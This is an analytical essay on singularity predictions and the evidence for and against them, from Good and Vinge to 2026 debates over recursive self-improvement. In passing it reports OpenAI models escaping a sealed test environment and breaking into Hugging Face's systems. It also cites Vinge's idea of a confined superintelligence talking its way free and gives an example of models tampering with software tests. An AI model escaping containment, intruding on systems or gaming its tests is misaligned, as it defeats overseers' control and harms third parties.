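# Singularity Optimism and Scepticism Among AI Researchers: Which Assumptions Can Be Tested?

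## What singularity predictions claim

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that nobody can foresee life beyond it. In most predictions the cause is artificial intelligence (AI). Machines would become as good as people at research and help to build better machines, eventually producing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann talking of "some essential singularity in the history of the race", and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described machines that design their own successors. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, quoted both and gave the word its present meaning in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

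In 2026 several leaders of AI companies said that the singularity had begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast released on July 25, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took this to mean that AI could now improve itself. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), a lecture he had just given to the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok. He concluded that "the singularity is here", pointing to AI's part in solving long-open mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He also said that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Elon Musk had already said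 in January that the singularity had begun, according to Kahn's *Welcome to the singularity* (2026), while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put humanity only "in the foothills".

Other researchers saw no runaway process in the same year. Much of the argument concerned an incident that OpenAI disclosed just before Altman's podcast, in which two of its models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney replied in Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) that a singularity needs machines that exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves, and that current systems do neither. Training fixes the numbers inside a language model before anyone uses it, so the models that broke into Hugging Face were not changed by doing so. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's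 *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, said that the models had been pursuing a task people gave them and that OpenAI could still shut them down. A commentator in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* granted that AI was "advancing unusually fast" but found "no evidence that machines have entered a runaway cycle beyond human control".

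None of these doubters denies that AI improved a great deal in 2026. Much of the disagreement is about what "singularity" means. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) notes that the term has no agreed measurable threshold. Altman himself has used it inconsistently. On a podcast released on December 6, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", about four months after saying it was already in it. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1, but in the same letter called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* defines it as the moment when AI generates better results than humans can, a much lower threshold than the one Riemer and Peter set.

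### Three predictions under one name

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, predicts that technology will steadily accelerate. In his best-known statement of this view, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicts that AI will reach human level around 2029 and that people will merge with their machines around 2045. Kahn quotes him as saying that this merger would free us from "the limitations of our biological bodies and brain". *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for a London think tank, gives Kurzweil's measure of the acceleration as the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. In the simplest case, such a quantity grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If it doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years and about a thousandfold in twenty. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil says that putting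 language into machines is a way of expanding who we are, and that "it will expand exponentially". The year 2045 matters because of the level this growth would have reached by then, since an exponential curve has no point at which growth suddenly changes.

Vinge predicted a horizon past which forecasting fails. In 1993 he described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new ...". People forecast by assuming that the actors of the future will be roughly like themselves, and minds much greater than ours would break that assumption. Vinge first noticed the problem in fellow science-fiction writers, who tried to extrapolate carefully and met "an opaque wall across the future". The name "singularity" suits this version of the prediction best. Eden traces it to the singularity at the centre of a black hole, which is hidden from outside observers, and doubts that it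 came from the mathematical singularity, a point where a quantity becomes infinite.

In 1965, Good predicted an intelligence explosion. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Those machines could design better ones again, leaving human intelligence far behind. This process, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

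If each generation of AI is twice as capable as the one before, recursive self-improvement leads to an explosion only if each generation also takes less time to build than the last. If every generation takes two years, capability doubles every two years, which is ordinary exponential growth of Kurzweil's kind, even if machines do all the work. If each generation takes longer than the last because the remaining improvements are harder to find, growth is slower than exponential. But if the first generation takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, the total time never exceeds four years, no matter how many generations are added. Physical limits would end the series at some point, but capability could increase a great deal before then.

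The original texts combine the three ideas. Vinge quotes Good at length and considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the event. Eden, after several years of collecting essays from both camps, concluded that every careful account of a singularity contains acceleration, a discontinuity and superintelligence. But it is possible to accept some of these ideas without the others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, one of Eden's contributors, accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity, arguing that on a cosmic scale the step need not be more important than earlier ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, complained in 2007 that the popular versions contradict each other. Kurzweil extends his curves well past the arrival of superhuman machines, while Vinge holds that nobody can extrapolate beyond that point. A smooth curve is also hard to reconcile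 with Good's sudden upswing.

Keeping the versions apart resolves some of the 2026 dispute. Clark quotes Vinge on throwing one's models away, yet he gives the bankers a fairly definite forecast that science as a whole will speed up in the coming years. Riemer and Peter were asking about self-improvement and superiority to humans, so they and Clark could both be right if science speeds up without an explosion being under way. Their point about fixed models is narrower than it looks, though, because a model that never changes can still write the code and run the experiments that produce its successor, which is what recursive self-improvement usually means.

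In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tries several definitions of the singularity and argues that none has been met. People can still switch AI off, so progress has not escaped human control. They have not merged with computers, and they can still foresee some of what is coming. By his count, current systems manage at most two of ten tasks that he thinks an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. He thinks superintelligence could come later, though "most likely not this decade". Even people who agree on a definition can disagree about whether it has been met, as did two South African experts in van Rooyen (2026), *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*.

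### Optimism as confidence

"Optimism" about the singularity here means confidence that it will come, whether or not the person welcomes it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is an optimist in this sense because he expects machines to become more intelligent than people, though he fears the result. So was Vinge, who opens his essay by announcing that the human era will soon be over and later lists human extinction as one possible outcome. A proponent is anyone who expects a singularity or an intelligence explosion, and a sceptic is anyone who thinks it unlikely, distant or beyond useful prediction.

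How optimistic people feel and whether they expect a singularity vary separately, sometimes within one person. In July Altman called the singularity "hugely positive, awesome for the world". In December he still expected it, but said he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and that there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go". Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, writes as an enthusiast for technology with a record of bold and correct forecasts about solar power and batteries, but he doubts that an explosion is coming soon.

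Some of the confusion between hope and expectation comes from the term itself. Eden observes that people use "singularity" both for the arrival of superintelligent machines, which many regard as a threat to human existence, and for the enhancement of human beings by technology, which its advocates hope will end disease and ageing. Kurzweil's merger is a kind of enhancement, but Good wrote about an ultraintelligent machine and hoped only that it would be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

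### The strong claim and the weak claim

Proponents also differ in how much they claim. The strong claim is that a singularity is inevitable. Vinge came close to it when he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He called its coming an "inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible. But the same essay describes how it might not happen. Brains might be far more powerful than most researchers supposed, and improvements in hardware might level off before computers caught up, in which case nothing would ever "wake up". Vinge thought people would inevitably build such machines if they could, and he was confident, but not certain, that they could.

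The weak claim is that a singularity is likely if certain conditions hold. Good's forecast was similarly modest. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Sceptics can also work with the weak claim. Naam agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, but he estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than current data suggest for the process to sustain itself. A proponent who disagrees can dispute the data or the model.

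The strong claim is much harder to argue about in that way. If a singularity is inevitable but has no date, no year that passes without one counts against the claim. Only a proof that a singularity is impossible would refute it. A singularity's arrival would not confirm the claim either, because an event can happen without having been inevitable. Researchers can investigate the weak claim by measuring whether a condition holds. If it does not, the reason for expecting a singularity becomes weaker, even though the "if" statement may remain true.

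Predictions are also easier to test when they give calendar years. Vinge gave them because enthusiasts had been promising human-level machines within thirty years for about thirty years, a pattern he credits the writer Charles Platt with pointing out. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

### Five assumptions

A prediction that AI will transform the world through a runaway process depends on five assumptions, which proponents do not always state:

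- Machines can match human researchers. AI becomes able to do the whole of a researcher's job, at least in AI research. That includes choosing which problem to work on and judging whether an answer is any good, as well as writing code and running experiments.
- Progress keeps its pace. AI goes on improving about as fast as it has in recent years, and the supply of chips, electricity, data and money that pays for the improvement does not run out first.
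- Self-improvement feeds on itself. Each gain in AI's ability speeds up the next gain, by enough to make up for the fact that later improvements may be harder to find.
- Capability changes the world. What AI can do in a laboratory or on a test becomes faster science, higher output and a different daily life, in spite of slow experiments, regulation and the habits of organisations.
- Nobody stops the process. No government, company or public movement halts the work or slows it enough to prevent a runaway. A war or a financial crash does not do so by accident.

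The strong claim requires all five assumptions to be certain, while the weak claim requires only that all five are likely to be true together. Some assumptions are much easier to test than others.

The three versions also depend on these assumptions to different degrees. Kurzweil's acceleration depends most on progress keeping its pace, and could continue for a long time with people doing the research. Good's explosion cannot happen unless machines match human researchers and self-improvement compounds, but it could in principle happen inside one company while the economy outside looked normal. Vinge's horizon requires that capability changes the world, since a superintelligence that was confined to a laboratory and influenced nothing would leave ordinary forecasts intact. If self-improvement were too weak to compound, Good's prediction would fail, but much of Kurzweil's would still hold.

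## The case that a singularity will come

Vinge and Kurzweil made the best-known arguments that a singularity will come. Both tried to show that nothing could hold the process back for good. Other proponents argue only that a singularity is likely, or that it might come soon enough that people should prepare for it. Those who made this weaker case in 2026 could point to AI systems that were already doing part of the work of AI research.

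### Vinge's three mechanisms

Vinge first wrote about the singularity in a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, call the piece the first published statement that a singularity is inevitable. Vinge wrote that the technical process "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". His 1993 essay gave more of an argument, in which Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms: technology accelerates, intelligent machines design better machines, and people compete for advantage.

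Vinge expected acceleration because computer hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades, and he assumed the curve would continue. He was also more confident because he saw several possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become intelligent by themselves, large networks might "wake up", people might work so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. By his own account, the first three routes depend largely on better hardware, so a stall in hardware would slow all three.

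Vinge based his argument for an intelligence explosion on an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt to new problems only as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can imagine an action's outcome before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would, he argued, differ from us as radically as we differ from the lower animals. He added that "there seems no reason" why progress would not then include creating still more intelligent machines, at shorter and shorter intervals. The jump in problem-solving speed from animals to humans did happen, but nobody can infer from it how hard later jumps would be, and the lack of a known obstacle is weak evidence that none exists.

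Vinge argued that competition rules out a deliberate halt. Even if every government understood the danger and feared it, he wrote, the work would continue, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that banned such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. He also doubted that a cautious developer could keep one confined, since a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually offer "helpful advice" that also set it free. Competition is a good reason to expect people to keep trying, but it doesn't make such a machine possible. It is also a weaker reason if rivals can sign an agreement and check that the others are keeping it.

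Vinge's doubts about hardware came partly from a 1992 workshop. He reported that most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If so, the computers of the day might have been ten billion times too weak, and chips might then become too complex for engineers to keep improving. Vinge's list of his writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

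### The law of accelerating returns

A stall in hardware would weaken Kurzweil's argument less, because he starts by conceding that every technology stalls. Moore's law is the observation that engineers can fit twice as many transistors on a chip about every two years. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) predicted that it would end by 2019, by which time he expected transistors to be only a few atoms wide. He answered "Don't bet on it" when asked whether that would end the exponential growth of computing.

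He reasoned that technology evolves, and that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. As computing becomes cheaper and more useful, people also spend more on improving it, which speeds up growth further. Growth from any one method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off as the method reaches its limits. Then a different method takes over and the overall growth continues. Fisher and Severini describe the result as "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the one before.

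Kurzweil's evidence was a graph of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second each delivered for $1,000 in constant dollars. The machines used five successive methods: mechanical calculators, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The growth rate itself increased, with speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

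From this and from the wider history of technology, Kurzweil concluded that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He expected a century's worth of progress, at the 2001 rate, in only 25 years, and about 20,000 years' worth in the twenty-first century as a whole. Both figures follow if the first decade runs at twice the 2001 rate and the rate doubles in each decade after that. The first decade then contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the first half of the third another 40. Growth never becomes infinite in Kurzweil's account. He says that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that the singularity will look like a rupture only to people who cannot keep up.

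The graph shows that a new method took over four times in about a century. Kurzweil's law is that a new method will always take over, and the feedback he describes only partly supports this. Better tools and more money make engineers more likely to find a successor, but they don't guarantee that one exists or that it will be ready when the old method stops improving. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis replies that growth across the whole series of methods will level off too. Kurzweil chose to measure speed per dollar because it combines many kinds of ingenuity, but a long exponential record in that quantity doesn't necessarily mean that science or daily life has sped up to match.

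Kurzweil applied the law far beyond computers, to the first cells, DNA and human evolution. Fisher and Severini report that he extended it back to the Big Bang in later work, and that he called the singularity our "destiny". Critics have often accused him of making a religious argument. A claim about the purpose of the universe is much harder to check than a claim about the price of computing, and Kurzweil needs something like it to conclude from a strong trend that the singularity is certain.

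Others had extrapolated in the same way from different data. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Chalmers's premises and Bostrom's conditions

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's idea into an argument whose steps people can accept or reject one at a time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for machines of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. There are three premises:

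1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. AI+ will in turn lead to AI++ soon after, with the same exception.

It follows that AI++ will arrive before too long, unless a defeater prevents it. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, whether people or machines, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters, a lack of interest in building such machines, and active prevention.

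He gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to build a copy that behaves the same way. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Neither argument depends on today's language models, which did not exist when he wrote.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Engineers can often improve a system they programmed or trained by giving it more computing power or a better learning method. An exact copy of a brain is harder to improve, because someone could make one without understanding why it works. Chalmers therefore needs the first human-level machine to come from what he calls an extendible method, one that people can develop further to build more intelligent machines.

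The intelligence explosion enters the argument in the third premise, which rests on Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines. This process leads to superintelligence only if each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design intelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than tenfold in 25 generations. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the size of the one before, the total gain never reaches 22%. Chalmers treats diminishing returns of this kind as a serious possibility.

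The argument gives only modest support to forecasts. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades or years. A superintelligence that arrived in 2200, after decades of slow improvement, would satisfy every premise. In a reply to 26 commentaries, he described the original article as a case for taking the possibility of a singularity seriously. The premises also make an exception for defeaters, so all three would remain true if a war or a ban stopped AI research.

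Chalmers thought the main obstacles would probably come from people choosing not to build such machines, more than from being unable to. Vinge was surer that people would want to build them than that they could. Combining Chalmers's confidence about ability with Vinge's confidence about motives gives a much stronger case than either of them made, but it requires setting aside the doubts of both.

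The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the risks of superintelligence, gave a simpler version in 2009. As Fisher and Severini summarise it, he named two conditions for a radical transformation of humanity: that current trends in technology continue, and that superintelligence is technically feasible. He thought both were likely but not guaranteed. Bostrom's conditions don't require machines to design their successors, so his argument could still hold if Good's feedback loop failed. They are also vaguer than Chalmers's premises, since "current trends" could mean the price of chips, the abilities of AI or the growth of the economy, and one of these may continue while another stops.

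More recent proponents often state the weak claim as a probability. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) see "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. They add that AI that can do the work of human researchers would "probably" compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

### The September 2026 paper

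On September 28, 2026, more than twenty researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which bases a version of the weak claim on recent data. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic speed-up of AI progress, caused by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less.

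The paper concentrates on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that go into an AI system. Software improvements can speed up AI research sooner than hardware improvements can, because better chips take years to design and manufacture, while a company can use a better model in its own research almost as soon as it exists. Each generation of AI would add to the research workforce and do more of the work of developing the next.

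Chan and colleagues estimate how large that workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way would give a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers employed by the leading companies. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems, and no such AI exists yet.

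More researchers don't help much if each new idea is much harder to find than the last. To weigh these effects against each other, the authors use a model from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort. A larger λ means that extra effort speeds up progress more, and a larger β means that further improvements get harder to find more quickly. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so the model has E rise in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research, which is the number of doublings of software quality that follow from one doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

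Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Using the average values behind those estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements alone now double training efficiency roughly every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, the next nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

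This simplified calculation starts at full automation and ignores any shortage of computing power or data. If the series continued forever, it would produce infinitely many doublings in about 19 months. The paper accepts that this is impossible, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. It also says that r must eventually fall below 1.

The value of r is uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the range that Ho and Whitfill consider 90% likely extends well below 1, to about 0.7 in one and 0.4 in the other. Computing power grew quickly over the years they studied, so some of the progress they credit to research may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true r lower than they estimate. But most estimates of r leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, and including these would raise it.

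Chan and colleagues look for evidence on the other possible bottlenecks and find less of it:

- **Computing power.** Researchers test ideas by running experiments. If those experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they do.
- **Data.** The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts, because a computer can tell them whether an attempt succeeded. In biology and similar fields, feedback is slower and costs more.
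- **Tasks that resist automation.** A theoretical model suggests that fast enough automation could overcome them, but there are no measurements of which tasks will stay difficult.
- **Time.** A large training run can take three months or more. Companies can improve an existing model without a full new run, though how far this can go is unclear.

The statement's conclusion is more careful than some of the headlines about it. It identifies "a coherent pathway" to an explosion that is consistent with the evidence, and treats full automation of AI research within a few years as a serious possibility. It also says that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably close. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported that its authors considered such an event far from certain. Clark signed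 the statement less than three weeks before telling the IMF that the singularity had begun, so he can hardly have meant that a self-sustaining explosion was already under way.

Their recommendations assume that AI progress can be controlled, which is hard to reconcile with a singularity being inevitable. They want governments to see how far companies have automated their research, and to develop ways of slowing it down. GovAI's summary of the paper lists a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities as one option.

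People who take this mechanism seriously still disagree about the odds. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Paul Christiano, who works on making AI safe, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will arrive within a year, provided nobody slows the work down.

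### Mathematics as a preview

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted those conversations, changed his mind in the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He bases much of this view on what happened in mathematics.

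Patel recalls that in 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. A year later they could barely solve any problems from a high school competition, and a year after that they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they solved open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously attempted. Then OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Its agents took 88 hours to find a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In his IMF lecture, Clark also listed the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question about polynomials, and said that in many such cases AI had supplied core insights.

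Patel argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics in which AI has advanced fastest. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He grants that mathematicians care most about new concepts, and value a difficult conjecture mainly because it may lead to them. But AI companies want something that works, so they will use a change to the training method if it produces a better model for the same money, even if no one can explain why it helps.

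He gives the example of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that today's language models are built on. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, believes that people could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already worked on its central idea, called attention. If he is right, someone could make some of the largest advances in AI by combining known ideas and testing the combinations. Current systems should be good at this because they are persistent and know many fields.

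One objection is that most research can't be checked quickly. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem was worth proving. In an interview with Patel, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. The mathematician Daniel Litt, in *The End of Mathematics* (2026), imagined a future in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. He presented this as a story about existing trends, not a prediction. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a less gloomy possibility, in which AI is vastly better than people at mathematics for several years but still worse at most office jobs. On that view, the proofs of 2026 are poor evidence that other kinds of work will soon be automated.

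Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answered in a later episode, applied the objection to AI research itself. Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, quotes her argument that somebody has to define a quantity before a machine can improve it. A badly chosen target rewards the wrong thing. For instance, a model trained to pass software tests may learn to tamper with them. Wu thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into targets that a machine cannot cheat.

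Patel replies that good targets already exist. During the main phase of training, a language model learns to predict text, and researchers measure how well it predicts text it has never seen. That is what they are trying to improve in this phase, so they don't need a substitute measure. He suggests other tests that don't depend on any particular method, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that advances in one area tend to help in others. Researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also works for images. They developed reasoning models on high school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models are now useful in many other fields.

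Wu also asked where the training data would come from. Patel had commissioned a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from improved filtering and model-generated text. Patel says ordinary machine learning researchers do that work, so an AI that could replace them could do it too.

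This is a good answer to the claim that AI research has no checkable goals. It also means that Patel doesn't need AI to be good at everything from the start. He says that current AI is worse than people at almost every job, and that a model which can solve Millennium Prize problems still can't edit his videos. His argument requires AI to become very good at AI research, and the resulting models to be better at everything else. The second step is an extrapolation from the past few years, when most abilities improved together. Models that improved in this way have usually also predicted text more accurately, but that accuracy doesn't directly measure whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem or run a long project.

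The comparison with mathematics also leaves out a difference in the resources needed to check a result. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language without running any experiment. To be sure that a new training method works at the largest scale, a company has to train a very large model with it, which can take months and a great deal of computing power. Researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, and Chan and colleagues think it plausible that further research would improve those predictions. But they also warn that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models, and they say the data to settle the question do not yet exist.

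## The case for doubt

Sceptics doubt the singularity for different reasons. Fisher and Severini call them "a more eclectic group" than the proponents, and think most of them reached their positions separately. Some philosophers deny that a computer could be intelligent at all. Some computer scientists expect superhuman machines but no runaway growth. Others say that proponents have too little evidence for so large a claim. Several of the best-informed sceptics of 2026 accept almost everything proponents say about recent progress, but doubt that future progress will go as fast or as far as proponents expect.

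### Whether a computer can really be intelligent

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that a computer program cannot produce a mind. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside send in questions in Chinese. The person matches the shapes against the rulebook and sends back the characters it prescribes. The answers are so good that the people outside think they come from a native speaker, but the person still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position because it too only follows rules for handling symbols. He concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, the property that makes a thought about something. He thought brains have this property because of their particular physical workings,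 and he allowed that an artificial device could have it too if it reproduced those workings.

In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Searle wrote that the machines proponents expect would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so nobody need fear that they will kill people of their own accord. He granted that only behaviour matters when a computer flies an aeroplane or wins at chess, but argued that a malicious superintelligence would need real malice, which requires consciousness. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour.

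An intelligence explosion, too, requires only behaviour. Suppose an AI system with no understanding in Searle's sense proposes a new training method and writes the code for it. Engineers use the code to train a new model, which turns out to be better at proposing training methods and writing code. The cycle can then repeat with the better model, whether or not any system in it understands what it is doing. Chalmers therefore sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence entirely by what a system does.

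He also shows that the argument works without the word "intelligence". It requires some ability, G, such that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with more G. People must be able to build a system with more G than they have. A second ability, H, that people care about must also rise with G. For example, G might be programming skill and H some form of reasoning. If these conditions hold, both abilities explode unless something prevents it.

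Part of Searle's objection still matters, though not as an argument against the explosion. If he was right, superintelligent machines might have no experiences, and people who hoped to live on as computer programs would leave behind only convincing imitations. A more practical doubt is that, in Chalmers's version of the explosion argument, an explosion in G increases only the abilities that rise with it. He finds this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. Programming skill might grow enormously while judgement about which problems matter barely improves. Researchers can test for that without first settling what understanding is.

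Other thinkers have argued for a limit on performance itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows, roughly, that no consistent set of formal rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used it to argue that human minds can do what no machine can. The physicist Roger Penrose later argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no computer program can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build machines that use the same processes. The argument has also become less relevant since November 2026, when a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The philosopher Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), thinks this might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. The proof does not refute Lucas or Penrose, but it shows that AI can help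 make major advances in mathematics even if human mathematicians have an ability that no computer can share.

### Whether people could build one

Fisher and Severini discuss the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden alongside Searle, but she did not share his doubt about what is possible in principle. She told Oxford University Press, in *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness* (2016), that there is "nothing magical about the mind/brain", and that if AI could equal human intelligence, it could probably surpass it. She nevertheless called the singularity "nonsense". She thought human-level AI would be too difficult and too expensive because it would require a complete theory of human psychology. Computing power would certainly increase, she said, but "we need powerful ideas, not just powerful hardware".

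Professor Margaret Boden told a Cambridge audience that people who expected AI with general human abilities within a century would be disappointed, according to Calum Chace's *Professor Margaret Boden's talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risks*. Her evidence was that AI was still very narrow. In the 1950s and 1960s, the field's pioneers had wanted one system that could see, speak, learn, create and move, and use all these abilities together on many kinds of problem. By 2016, she said, most researchers had given up on this and turned to specialised tasks. The best attempt to model emotion that she could name was MINDER, a program that simulated a nursemaid looking after several babies. It weighed urgent tasks, such as keeping a baby out of a ditch, against tasks that could wait, but it captured only certain aspects of anxiety.

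Language models have made much of this outdated. A single model can now write software, translate, discuss a picture and work on unsolved mathematics, and building it did not require a complete theory of human psychology. But the pioneers' full ambition remains unmet. Patel calls even GPT-6 a narrow intelligence. Robots are still clumsy, and according to Patel's summary of their conversation, Ege Erdil predicts that they will fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

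Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a similar case against Kurzweil in 2011. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that faster hardware would not produce human-level AI without the right software. To get that software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045, Kurzweil's date, because science would have to speed up enormously.

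Allen and Greaves expected science to slow down, and called the reason the "complexity brake". The more closely scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. The brain was a leading example, because closer study kept revealing more variation between neurons. But they accepted, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), that the complexity would one day stop increasing, since the brain is finite. Their claim was about the pace of progress, and they did not say that the goal was permanently out of reach.

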